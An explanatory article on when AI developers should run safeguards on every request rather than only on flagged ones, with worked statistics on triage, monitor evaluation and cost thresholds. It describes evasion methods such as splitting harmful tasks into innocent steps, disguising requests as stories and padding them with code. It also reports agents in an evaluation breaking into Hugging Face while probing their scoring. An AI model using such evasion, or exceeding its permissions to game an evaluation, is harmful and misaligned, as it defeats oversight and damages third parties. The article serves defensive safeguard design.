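# Safeguards for every AI request or only for flagged ones, when risk is hard to predict

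## The choice between safeguards for all requests and for flagged ones

To limit the harm their models can do, AI developers use safeguards such as filters that read requests and answers, staff who review suspicious cases, and technical limits on what a model can access. A developer can apply a safeguard to every request or only to those that an earlier check has flagged as risky. Applying it to every request costs more and hinders more ordinary users. If it applies only to flagged requests, its effectiveness depends on how well the check identifies risk, and many requests give little indication of whether they are risky.

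A student preparing for a field course might ask an AI model "How to isolate virus from bat guano?", and so might someone who wants a pathogen for a weapon. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) include the question in *BioTIER*, a set of 542 biology prompts that experts wrote to test when AI models refuse. They place it in their middle tier, research with notable potential for misuse, and think models should decline such questions from the general public but answer them for users whose identity or profession has been checked. Developers disagree widely about where to draw these lines. Of the 398 prompts that *BioTIER* marks for refusal, only 10 were refused by all 52 tested models in at least seven of ten tries.

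A developer does not know who is asking the bat question. It has to decide whether to apply its expensive protections to every such question or only to those that a cheaper check flags.

### What the safeguards cost

Three kinds of safeguard recur in this decision, and their costs differ a good deal.

A classifier is an automated system, usually a smaller AI model, that reads a request, an answer or both and estimates whether the content is harmful. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, names computing cost and delay as the main drawbacks of using language models as classifiers, and both grow with the number of inputs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has built classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its paper *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first generation added 23.7% to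 computing costs and raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. The next generation adds about 1% to computing costs and refuses 0.05% of harmless queries. Such refusals are one form of overblocking, which also includes delaying a legitimate request or giving it a worse answer.

Human reviewers may judge grey areas better than software does, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, but they are slow and hard to scale up, and they may read private material. At one minute per request, a million requests would take one person nearly 16,700 hours, or about eight years of full-time work. Review after the fact also requires records. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that users of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 must accept that the company keeps their prompts and the model's outputs for 30 days. This reduces privacy for all users, including those whose requests no reviewer opens.

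A sandbox is an isolated environment for an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by running commands and changing files. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a sandbox for the company's programming tool Claude Code that lets the agent change files only in its working folder and routes internet access through a controlled server. These limits make the agent less useful, because a task that needs a blocked file or website stops until the user gives permission. The older method, asking the user to approve each command, also interrupts work, and Anthropic warns of "approval fatigue", in which people who click "approve" all day stop paying attention to what they approve. Fixed limits can also fail, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that failures along permitted routes out of the sandbox led the company to revise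 its designs.

### Universal, targeted and mixed arrangements

A universal safeguard applies to every request, while a targeted safeguard applies only to requests, users or actions that an earlier check, called triage, has flagged. A targeted safeguard gives no protection against anything triage misses.

Most real systems combine the two, because even a safeguard meant only for flagged requests needs some check on every request to decide which to flag. The usual form is a cascade, in which a check that uses little compute runs on all traffic and passes suspicious cases to a more accurate check that uses more. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one version in which a small classifier screened every exchange and sent about 10% of them to a second classifier that used roughly three times as much compute. A flag at the first stage leads to a second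 check rather than a refusal, so the first stage can raise many false alarms without annoying users. The paper's final system starts with a probe, a classifier that needs very little extra compute because it reads the main model's internal activations, which are numbers the model already computes as it produces text.

Human review normally comes later in the same chain. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, where authorised employees assess flagged content when the automated classifier is not confident enough or the context is complex. A sandbox, by contrast, usually sets the same limits in advance on everything an agent does inside it. A developer therefore decides separately for each layer whether to apply it to all requests or only to flagged ones.

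### Why a single request reveals so little

The text of a request usually doesn't show why the person is asking. The guide for human labellers in *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users perceive AI guardrails, defines a request as ambiguous if it could reasonably be read as benign or malicious. The study pairs its queries with both kinds of motive. For example, a question about making fire without matches comes once from a camper preparing for a trip and once from someone with bad intentions.

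Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond when the same task is framed differently. Their benchmark, *OpenSafeIntent*, contains 115 sets of prompts, each with a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of one task. Models often failed to stay safe across all three versions, and small changes in the wording of an ambiguous prompt could change an answer from safe to unsafe. Real traffic is probably harder to handle, because the benchmark's malicious prompts contain signs of their intent, whereas a careful attacker would send the ambiguous version.

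Much knowledge is also dual use, meaning that it has both legitimate and harmful uses, so the topic of a request is weak evidence of whether the request is harmful. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples from medicine. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Those who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A filter that judged requests by topic would flag a request for help with either job. Capable malicious actors also know how to present dangerous work as ordinary research.

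A user can also spread a harmful task over many requests. Someone preparing a fraud might ask for a summary of a company's public staff page, then for a polite reminder about an overdue invoice, then for help with a web form. Each request is routine office work, so a check that examines one request at a time would find nothing wrong. The Frontier Model Forum lists this as a known weakness of classifiers built by prompting a language model. It says users can get around them by splitting a malicious task into harmless-looking steps or distributing it across several accounts.

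AI agents can cause damage even when the user means no harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR concluded in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. The activity also affected parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, and OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks while it strengthened isolation, network controls and monitoring. Nobody had asked for a break-in, so OpenAI could hardly have predicted one by reading the request more closely, and its fixes were mostly to the environment the agents ran in.

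### The argument that safety is not a property of the model

In their March 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, published in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that an output's harmfulness usually depends on how it is used. The user controls how much of that context the model sees, and a user with bad intentions can leave it out. The model then lacks the information it needs to decide correctly, however well its developer has trained it.

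Phishing is their clearest case. A phishing email is an ordinary email, perhaps a deadline reminder with a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model never sees. To make a model refuse all phishing emails, a developer would have to make it refuse to write emails. Disinformation is similar because a propagandist can ask for accurate news summaries and add the misleading framing afterwards.

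A filter will therefore turn away some innocent users or let some misuse through, and better training cannot supply the missing facts needed to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor would rely mainly on defences at the point where attacks reach their targets, such as email scanners and blacklists of web addresses. They also think it is far easier to judge an account after the fact than a query as it arrives, because an account may have hundreds of queries and sometimes a real attack to match them against.

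The argument has limits, some of which Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in the essay. Certain content, such as AI-generated sexual images of children, is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so a model can refuse to produce it without knowing the context. They first listed intimate images made without the subject's consent as another exception, then withdrew the example in a correction because a model cannot know whether the subject consented. They still consider a blanket refusal to generate nudes a worthwhile tradeoff for many developers, which a blanket refusal to write emails would not be. Developers may know equally little about users' intent in both cases, but they can reasonably block all nudes because the lost use is small compared with the harm.

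Their biology example is more dated. They wrote that information on creating pathogens was readily available online and that the hard parts were obtaining materials and doing the laboratory work. Since then, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) has found that access to language models often raised novices to expert level or above on computer-based tasks, and that the models' safeguards did little to hinder them. Evidence from physical laboratories is weaker. Marshall and colleagues cite a randomised trial with mid-2025 models that found no statistically significant overall benefit for novices, but so many participants in both groups failed to complete the work that the trial could easily have missed one. Anthropic now judges that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant help. A wrong decision about whether to answer could therefore do more harm than before,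 and it is still hard to tell who is asking.

Narayanan and Kapoor also set a very high standard. They argue that a model would have to refuse every kind of bioengineering request for anyone to be sure it could not assist bioterrorists, and Anthropic came close to that when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. But developers seldom need to be sure, and a filter that stops a good part of the misuse can be worth having even though it cannot determine what users intend. Cullen O'Keefe's reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, makes the related objection that some protections make sense in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements against either do not help a developer choose.

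### A million requests

An invented example shows how much an uncertain filter can achieve. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and a check flags 50,000 requests, including 60 of the harmful ones. Flagging 5% of traffic is realistic for a first screening. United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent* reports that Anthropic's probe flags about 5.5%.

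| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Harmless | 49,940 | 949,960 | 999,900 |
| Total | 50,000 | 950,000 | 1,000,000 |

Five quantities describe this result:

- The base rate is the share of all requests that are harmful: 100 in 1,000,000, or 0.01%.
- Sensitivity is the share of harmful requests that the check flags: 60 in 100, or 60%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the check flags: 49,940 in 999,900, or about 5%.
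- Precision is the share of flagged requests that are in fact harmful: 60 in 50,000, or 0.12%.
- Unflagged risk is the share of unflagged requests that are harmful: 40 in 950,000, or about 0.004%.

A precision of 0.12% means that only about one flag in 833 is correct. The check is still informative, because a flagged request is 12 times as likely to be harmful as an average one and about 28 times as likely as an unflagged one. Precision is low because harmful requests are rare. It equals sensitivity times the base rate, divided by the share of traffic flagged, here 0.6 × 0.0001 ÷ 0.05. Even if the check caught all 100 harmful requests with the same number of false alarms, precision would be only 0.2%. If it caught 60, at least half of its flags would be correct only if it flagged no more than 60 of the 999,900 harmless requests, a false positive rate of 0.006%.

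The effect of flagging 50,000 requests depends on which safeguard the developer applies to them. If the developer refuses them all, it turns away 49,940 legitimate requests to stop 60 harmful ones. If it passes them to a better classifier, that classifier handles a twentieth of the traffic, and most users with legitimate requests never notice. Human reviewers who spent a minute on each flagged request would need about 833 hours.

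None of these options covers the 40 harmful requests among the 950,000 that the check did not flag. The developer investigates only flagged requests, so it cannot count the missed ones directly and has to estimate both the base rate and the check's sensitivity by other means. Extending a safeguard to all unflagged requests would take 23,750 further checks for each harmful request it could reach. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the resources each check takes and how much harm one missed request can do.

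## Measuring how well harmful requests can be told apart

In the example of a million requests, the number of misses was given as 40 out of 100. A real service has to estimate that number before relying on triage. The developer first decides how many false alarms it can tolerate, then measures sensitivity at that false positive rate on a test set that resembles real traffic. It repeats the measurement for each kind of misuse, then checks a random sample of the requests that triage let through. Several published results show how much skipping one of these steps can make a check look better than it is.

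### The ROC curve and the area under it

Most classifiers give each request a score, and the developer chooses a threshold above which a request is flagged. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this tradeoff by plotting the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the sensitivity on the vertical axis for every possible threshold.

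The area under the curve, or AUC, summarizes the curve in one number. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

AUC doesn't depend on the threshold or the base rate, so it is convenient for comparing classifiers. But it averages sensitivity over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%, and a large service can use only the lowest of these rates. On a million requests, a false positive rate of 1% means about 10,000 false alarms, but the part of the curve below 1% contributes at most 0.01 to the AUC. Suppose that 1% of harmless requests score higher than every harmful request, and the other 99% score lower. The AUC is then 0.99, but any threshold that keeps the false positive rate under 1% misses every harmful request.

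Real classifiers show a milder form of the problem. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) compares methods for detecting harmful intent from the internal activations of 12 models. Two of the methods differ by only 0.007 in average AUC, but at a false positive rate of 1%, one catches 79.7% of harmful requests and the other catches 70.6%. Another method, with an AUC of 0.962, catches 60.7%.

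Coarse scores can make low false positive rates unreachable. If a monitor rates cases from 1 to 10 and gives a 10 to 3% of harmless ones, no threshold can bring the false positive rate below 3% unless it flags nothing. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) allowed monitors a false positive rate of up to 10%. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had an AUC of about 0.95 on one type of attack but caught only 55% of the attacks, because a threshold of 9 exceeded the 10% limit and the only threshold left was 10. At a limit of 2%, five of the six main results for a monitor built on Google's Gemma 4 had no usable threshold, even though that monitor averaged five ratings to get finer scores.

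A developer should therefore start with how many flagged requests the step after triage can handle. If reviewers can handle 5,000 requests in a million, the developer should compare classifiers by their sensitivity at a false positive rate of about 0.5%.

### How test sets flatter a classifier

The harmful and harmless examples in a test set often differ in ways that have little to do with harm, and a classifier can score well by picking up on those differences. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested whether a classifier could flag an agent's harmful web page fetches before they happened. In the harmful examples, the user wanted the page for a harmful purpose. In the harmless ones, neutral phrases replaced both the harmful topic and the harmful action. A probe reading the agent's activations reached an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, depending on the model. A simple text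 classifier using only short strings of characters did about as well, so the wording alone was enough to separate the two groups.

The researchers then had OpenAI's GPT-4o write 296 harmless requests on the same topics, with protective, educational or fact-checking aims. At its original threshold, the probe flagged 91–100% of them. In a service used by many biologists or security staff, it would have worked almost like a ban on the topic. A stricter threshold held the false positive rate to 5% with the new requests included, but the probe then caught only 19–86% of harmful fetches, depending on the model. After the researchers retrained the probe and the text classifier with the new requests, both caught 98.4–100% of harmful fetches at the same false positive rate.

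Training and testing should therefore both include harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones, but the scores after retraining may still be inflated. Nawal and colleagues caution that GPT-4o wrote the harmless requests, that all requests followed fixed templates and that each classifier served only one model. Because the harmful requests derive from an existing benchmark, the classifiers may partly have learned to recognise GPT-4o's style. The success of the simple text classifier fits that explanation.

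Harmful exchanges also make up a far larger share of test sets than of real traffic, which inflates precision. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, trained classifiers to detect harmful exchanges with a model. The best one caught 87.6% of the harmful exchanges with a precision of 75%, on a test set in which 3.56% of exchanges were harmful, so its false positive rate was about 1.1%. In the example of a million requests, where 0.01% are harmful, the same classifier would have a precision of about 0.8%.

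A classifier can also score well or badly depending on whether "harmful" describes the prompt or the response. Mishra and colleagues gave about 6,000 prompts to seven models. The source datasets labelled 53% of the prompts malicious, but only 8.5% drew a harmful response from even one model. The prompt's label matched the response's label in 50.46% of all prompt-response pairs. Part of the gap arises because some datasets labelled attempts to override a model's instructions as malicious, whether or not the goal was harmful. The prompt's label is more relevant for finding people with bad intentions, but if the aim is to stop harmful output, a prompt that the model would refuse anyway hardly needs a further safeguard.

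### Results by type of misuse

An overall score can hide a type of misuse that a check barely detects. The benchmark by Pramod and colleagues shows this by testing the same monitors on two types of attack. It contains about 6,200 transcripts of an agent that works for a user with tools such as email and web search. In a decomposition attack, the user splits a harmful goal into three to thirteen innocent-looking requests. In a prompt injection attack, the agent obeys a harmful instruction in something it reads, such as an email. The benchmark also includes harmless transcripts for comparison and versions of the decomposition attacks in which the agent refuses partway through.

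The monitors are mostly language models that read each transcript as it grows and rate how suspicious it is. Their accuracy depended heavily on their instructions. A Gemma 4 monitor told to judge the intent of the whole conversation had an AUC of 0.96 on decomposition attacks but 0.52 on injections, which is close to guessing. When told to judge the agent's latest action instead, it scored 0.95 and 0.99. The injection score improved because every injection transcript contains the malicious instruction, even the harmless ones where the agent ignores it, so only the agent's behaviour distinguishes harmful transcripts from harmless ones.

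The monitor's size also mattered, especially for injections. The table compares monitors of four sizes from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, all judging the agent's actions. Sensitivity is the highest each monitor reached with a false positive rate of at most 10%.

| Monitor size (parameters) | Decomposition: AUC | Decomposition: sensitivity | Injection: AUC | Injection: sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
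| 2 billion | 0.90 | 77.9% | 0.81 | 46.3% |
| 4 billion | 0.94 | 89.5% | 0.92 | 72.9% |
| 9 billion | 0.95 | 92.6% | 0.96 | 87.8% |
| 27 billion | 0.95 | 94.9% | 0.98 | 99.8% |

A developer who tested only on decomposition attacks might reasonably choose the 4-billion-parameter monitor to save money, but would then miss more than a quarter of injections. However, a larger model does not make up for the wrong instructions. When the 27-billion-parameter monitor judged the whole conversation, its AUC on injections was only 0.61, well below that of the smallest monitor in the table.

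Classifiers built for safety had the same weakness. Meta's Llama Guard 4 had an AUC of 0.91 on decomposition attacks and 0.80 on injections, and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard had AUCs of 0.90 and 0.63.

The benchmark also measures timing, since a flag that comes after an agent has sent stolen data is of little use. A flag counts as well timed if it falls between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harmful goal. On decomposition attacks, the best Gemma monitor's flags were well timed in only about half of cases. Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early. The researchers examined 21 of these and found that 18 concerned preparation, such as drafting a phishing message. An early flag may be useful if it leads to a closer look, but ending the session will also stop people whose work merely resembles preparation for an attack.

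In one test, the agent refused at the first harmful step, so Pramod and colleagues count any flag as a false alarm. On most models, monitors that judged actions still flagged 28–48% of these transcripts. Whether these flags are mistakes depends on what they are for. Blocking achieves nothing once the agent has refused, but a reviewer looking for malicious users would want to see the case.

All these figures come from artificial data. One Gemma model wrote the agent's side of every transcript and simulated the tools' output. The attacks don't adapt to the monitor, as real attackers can, so the scores are probably better than a monitor would achieve in use.

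### Thresholds with a guaranteed false-alarm rate

A threshold that produces 1% false alarms in a test may produce 2% in use, simply because of chance in the test sample. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use a statistical method called risk control to allow for this. The developer scores *n* harmless examples and picks the most sensitive threshold that satisfies

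(number of false alarms + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ target rate.

The added 1 treats the next request as if it were certain to raise a false alarm. The false positive rate on new requests then stays at or below the target, averaged over the samples the developer might have drawn. A stricter version keeps the rate below the target with a chosen probability, such as 95%, but usually needs more examples and catches fewer harmful requests. Even if no example raises a false alarm, the formula requires at least 999 harmless examples for a target of 0.1%.

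In tests on harmful conversations, the false-alarm rate stayed within the target. Sensitivity was close to 100% on a dataset with a specially trained classifier, but below 80% with Llama Guard on conversations in which testers had tried to provoke harmful answers. The method only sets the threshold, so it cannot improve a poor classifier.

The guarantee assumes that the examples have correct labels and come from the same distribution as the traffic in use. A new product or a new group of users can break that assumption, and the calibration data won't show it. The guarantee also covers only false alarms. Schirmer and colleagues describe a version that limits misses instead, but it needs harmful examples. A target miss rate of 5% requires at least 19, and with only 19 the monitor must catch every one. Finding 19 examples may be feasible, but they also have to represent future attacks, and attackers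 have an incentive to try new methods.

### Changes between test and use

Google DeepMind ran into this problem when it built probes to detect when users ask its Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of these probes on several kinds of input that differed from the training data. The table compares two probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model prompted to act as a classifier. The look-alike requests are harmless questions about security, such as how a past breach worked.

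| | Attention probe | Windowed probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Disguised attacks missed | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Ordinary short requests flagged | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short look-alike requests flagged | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |

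The attention probe and the windowed probe perform almost equally on short attacks. But the attention probe missed nearly nine in ten long attacks, which the researchers made by placing harmful requests before, after or among large amounts of computer code. That probe takes a weighted average over the whole prompt, so a few harmful lines have little effect on the score. The windowed probe averages over ten tokens at a time (a token is a word or part of one) and uses the highest result. This solved the problem without training on long prompts, which had raised training costs 22-fold. A more extreme version, in which the attention probe used only its highest-scoring tokens, caught every long attack but also flagged 44% of long harmless prompts.

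Multi-turn conversations remained difficult even though the training data included some. Disguised attacks were harder still. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each harmful request once, as a natural part of a story, and the windowed probe missed more than two in five of these. A determined attacker can keep trying different rewrites.

Changing the subject of requests can reduce a classifier's accuracy as much as changing their format. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 flagged 85% of violations in a curated test but 54% of prompt injections, with similar false positive rates of 9% and 10%. Llama Guard 3's categories describe harmful content, which an injected instruction to send an email may not contain. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested three classifiers on risky medical questions. Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma each blocked more than 98% of the harmful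 ones, while OpenAI's moderation tool blocked only 46%, apparently because it handled disguised questions poorly. Llama Guard also blocked 6.4% of the harmless clinical questions, compared with 1.3% for ShieldGemma. A developer could hardly have predicted these differences just from knowing that all three are established safety products.

A developer can roughly estimate how much sensitivity will drop on unfamiliar attacks by leaving a whole topic or type of attack out of the training data and then testing on it. The developer needs to repeat the tests whenever the product or its users change. A probe also needs retesting after any update to the main model, because it reads that model's activations.

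### Checking a random sample of unflagged traffic

To estimate how much harm is getting past triage in actual use, the developer can have reviewers label a random sample of unflagged requests and calculate the share that is harmful. Tests with known attacks cannot provide this estimate.

Often the sample will contain no harmful requests, but it still sets an upper limit on the risk. If the true unflagged risk is *p*, the chance that *n* random requests are all harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−*pn*). This chance falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3, so if all *n* requests are harmless, the 95% upper bound on the risk is about 3/*n*. To show that fewer than 1 in 20,000 unflagged requests are harmful, a developer needs a sample of about 60,000 requests, all harmless. Labelling them at one minute each takes 1,000 hours.

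The sample must also contain no harmful requests, which is unlikely if the true risk is only just below the limit. In the example of a million requests, the risk among unflagged requests was 1 in 23,750. A sample of 60,000 from similar traffic would contain two or three harmful requests on average, and would contain none only about 8% of the time. With two harmful requests in the sample, the upper bound rises to about 6.3/*n*, or 1 in 9,500. If the true risk were a tenth of the limit, the sample would contain no harmful requests about three times in four.

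Even a clean sample of that size leaves sensitivity uncertain. A risk of 1 in 20,000 across 950,000 unflagged requests could still mean about 47 misses. If triage caught 60 harmful requests, its sensitivity could be as low as 56%. By the same rule, showing a sensitivity of at least 90% would take a sample of about 430,000 unflagged requests with no harmful ones among them.

Labelling errors matter more as harm becomes rarer. If reviewers recognise only half of the harmful requests they read, a clean sample supports a bound of 6/*n* rather than 3/*n*. False cases can also outnumber real ones. A reviewer who wrongly marks one harmless request in 1,000 as harmful would produce about 60 false cases in a sample of 60,000, against perhaps two or three real ones. In the study by Mishra and colleagues, two people labelled the same 1,050 exchanges. One marked 161 as harmful and the other 103, and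 they disagreed on more than 7%. At that rate, a sample of 60,000 would have about 4,500 disputed labels. Disagreement on ordinary traffic is probably lower, because harmful exchanges are much rarer there, but it would have to be thousands of times lower not to matter here. A second review of every case marked harmful removes most false ones with little extra work. The developer can find out how much reviewers miss by mixing known harmful requests into their work.

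Each sample should include enough activity to show the harm. A reviewer who sees only one step of a decomposition attack will correctly label it harmless, so for these attacks the developer has to sample whole conversations or all of an account's activity. Each sample then takes longer to review and exposes more of people's private material.

A developer can reduce the work by sampling more heavily where it expects harm. It might sample one in 10 of the requests that scored just below the threshold and one in 100 of the rest, then count each harmful request in the first group as 10 and each in the second as 100. If most missed harm lies near the threshold, this gives a more precise estimate for the same effort. The second group still needs a sizeable sample, because a well-disguised attack may get a very low score.

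### When harm is too rare or too late to label

A service may have only a few real cases of the most serious kinds of misuse in a year, or none. The harm may come months after the request, and the developer may never learn of it. Reviewers therefore have to label something they can observe, such as whether an answer gave specific help with a prohibited task. These labels measure the rate of policy violations, only some of which lead to harm.

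When harmful requests are rare, a developer can also measure the miss rate by planting some. Testers send harmful requests through the live system, and the developer counts how many the triage step flags. If it catches all 300 planted attacks, the rule of three puts the miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence. This takes far less work than collecting 60,000 labels, but the bound applies only to attacks like the ones the testers invented, and the test doesn't measure how many real attacks occur.

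The overlap between two different checks run on the same traffic can give an estimate of how many harmful requests it contains. Suppose one check finds 60 harmful requests, another finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The second check found half of the first one's cases, so if the checks work independently, its 50 are probably about half of all harmful requests, and the total is about 100. Ecologists use the same method to count animals. The estimate is too low when both checks miss the same requests, as classifiers trained on similar data tend to do, so pairing a classifier with reports from outside the company is likely to work better than pairing two classifiers.

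Developers can also forecast a related quantity, the chance that the model gives a harmful answer. They estimate this chance for each request in a modest sample, for instance by generating many answers to it. They then use the highest estimates to project how the risk from the worst request grows with the number of requests. Suppose the riskiest of 1,000 requests has a 1 in 100,000 chance of drawing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 10,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. If the pattern continued, the riskiest of a million would have a 1 in 100 chance.

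The developer can make such a forecast before seeing any harmful answers, but only by assuming that the pattern continues well beyond the data. This assumption is more reasonable for ordinary users, whose future requests resemble past ones, than for attackers who search for the rare request that works. If the range of plausible estimates is wide, the developer should use the upper bound on unflagged risk, rather than the best guess, when deciding whether a safeguard should cover all traffic.

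## Calculating when a safeguard should cover every request

An upper bound on unflagged risk is useful only if the developer knows how much risk is too much. The developer can calculate that threshold from the safeguard's cost and the harm it prevents, then compare it with the risk in any group of requests.

### The threshold rule

Let *c* be the cost of applying a safeguard to one request, *L* the average harm that a harmful request causes if nothing stops it, and *e* the share of that harm the safeguard prevents. In a group where a share *p* of requests is harmful, applying the safeguard to one request prevents harm worth *peL* on average. The safeguard pays if *peL* > *c*, which is the same as

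*p* > *c* ÷ (*eL*).

The right-hand side is the threshold, which rises with the burden of the safeguard and falls as the safeguard becomes more effective or the harm more serious. Doctors reason the same way about treatment. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a hypothetical drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by 10% but gives 1% of patients a side effect just as bad. The drug is worth taking only for patients whose risk exceeds 1% ÷ 10%, or 10%. If it cut the risk by 20%, the threshold would be 5%.

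Triage splits requests into flagged and unflagged groups, and the rule applies to each. If even the unflagged requests' risk exceeds the threshold, the safeguard should cover every request. If only the flagged requests' risk exceeds it, the safeguard should cover only those. If both risks fall below it, the safeguard isn't worth using for either group.

The cost *c* includes delay, lost privacy and wrongful refusals as well as computing and staff time. If a filter wrongly refuses 0.05% of harmless requests and each refusal costs the user $2, these refusals add a tenth of a cent to *c*. The harm *L* is an average over all harmful requests, including the many that lead to no actual harm. It should count only harm the user could not have done without the model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) models AI misuse this way, subtracting the expected harm without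 AI from the expected harm with it.

### Thresholds for a million requests

In the example of a million requests, 60 of the 50,000 flagged requests were harmful, a risk of 1 in 833. Among the 950,000 unflagged requests, 40 were harmful, a risk of 1 in 23,750. Leaving out the cost of triage for now, the developer can compare 833 and 23,750 with *eL*/*c*, the harm prevented per harmful request divided by the cost per request. If *eL*/*c* is between the two, the safeguard should cover only flagged requests. If it is above 23,750, the safeguard should cover every request, and if it is below 833, the developer should not use the safeguard.

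Suppose a classifier costs one cent per request and prevents half the harm. Running it only on flagged requests is right if the average harmful request does between about $17 and $475 of damage. For a human review that costs 50 cents and prevents 80% of the harm, the range is about $520 to $14,800. If the average damage is $5,000, which is above the classifier's range but within the human review's, the developer should run the classifier on all traffic and, considering each safeguard separately, send reviewers only flagged requests.

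Comparing universal coverage only with no safeguard can lead to the wrong choice. Covering every request costs 1,000,000*c* and prevents harm worth 100*eL*, so it is better than no safeguard when *eL*/*c* exceeds 10,000. But when *eL*/*c* is 15,000, universal coverage yields a net gain of 500,000*c*, while targeting yields 850,000*c*. The extra 950,000 checks cost more than the harm they prevent by covering 40 additional harmful requests.

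The range in which targeting is the right choice depends heavily on how well triage works. Each row of the table assumes that triage flags 50,000 requests.

| Harmful requests flagged, out of 100 | Flagged risk | Unflagged risk | Values of *eL*/*c* for which targeting is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 in 526 | 1 in 190,000 | 526 to 190,000 |
| 60 | 1 in 833 | 1 in 23,750 | 833 to 23,750 |
| 20 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 11,875 | 2,500 to 11,875 |
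| 5 (random flagging) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | None |

With the best check, the top of the range is 361 times the bottom. With a check that catches 20, it is less than five times the bottom, and with random flagging the range shrinks to a single point at 10,000. A weaker check therefore makes targeting the right choice less often, and the best alternative depends on *eL*/*c*. Replacing the check that catches 60 with the one that catches 20 makes universal coverage the best option if *eL*/*c* is 15,000, but makes it best to drop the safeguard if *eL*/*c* is 1,000.

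A group of unflagged requests can also be risky enough to cover even when the average unflagged request is not. Suppose 100,000 of the unflagged requests belong to long conversations and include 30 of the 40 missed cases. Their risk is 1 in 3,333, compared with 1 in 85,000 for the rest. At an *eL*/*c* of 10,000, the developer should extend the safeguard to long conversations and leave the other unflagged requests alone. By the same logic, the developer can flag every request whose estimated risk exceeds *c*/(*eL*), instead of flagging a fixed 5% of traffic. A lower *c* or a more serious harm reduces this cut-off, until the safeguard covers all traffic.

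All of this treats the risks as fixed, although attackers who learn what triage flags can raise the unflagged risk by changing their requests.

### Adding the cost of triage

Triage adds a cost to every request that universal coverage may avoid. If triage costs 1% as much as the safeguard per request, the range for targeting narrows slightly, to between 1,000 and 23,500. At 10%, the range is 2,500 to 21,250, and at 55% it disappears.

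The 55% is the cost of triage, relative to universal coverage, at which targeting stops being better value. Triage in the example catches 60% of harmful requests, so targeting prevents 60% of the harm that universal coverage would. Applying the safeguard to 5% of traffic costs 5% as much as applying it to everything. If triage adds another 55%, targeting costs 60% as much as universal coverage and gives 60% of the benefit. In general, targeting can be the best option only if the share of harmful requests that triage catches is larger than the share of all requests it flags plus the cost of triage as a share of the cost of universal coverage.

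In the two-stage classifier that Cunningham and colleagues describe, the first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of exchanges. Judged on compute alone, such a design makes sense only if the first stage catches more than about 43% of harmful exchanges. A probe uses so little compute that it can be worthwhile even if it catches a much smaller share. Triage also requires repeatedly labelling samples of unflagged exchanges, which adds to its cost. If the developer would run the triage check anyway, for example to keep records of misuse, the cost of the check can be left out of the comparison.

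### When the harm is uncertain or very large

The benefit of a safeguard is proportional to *L*, so a developer that wants the best average result should use the mean of its estimates rather than the most likely value. Suppose it thinks *eL*/*c* is probably 5,000 but has a 10% chance of being 500,000. The mean is 54,500, which is high enough to justify universal coverage, even though targeting would be better at the most likely value.

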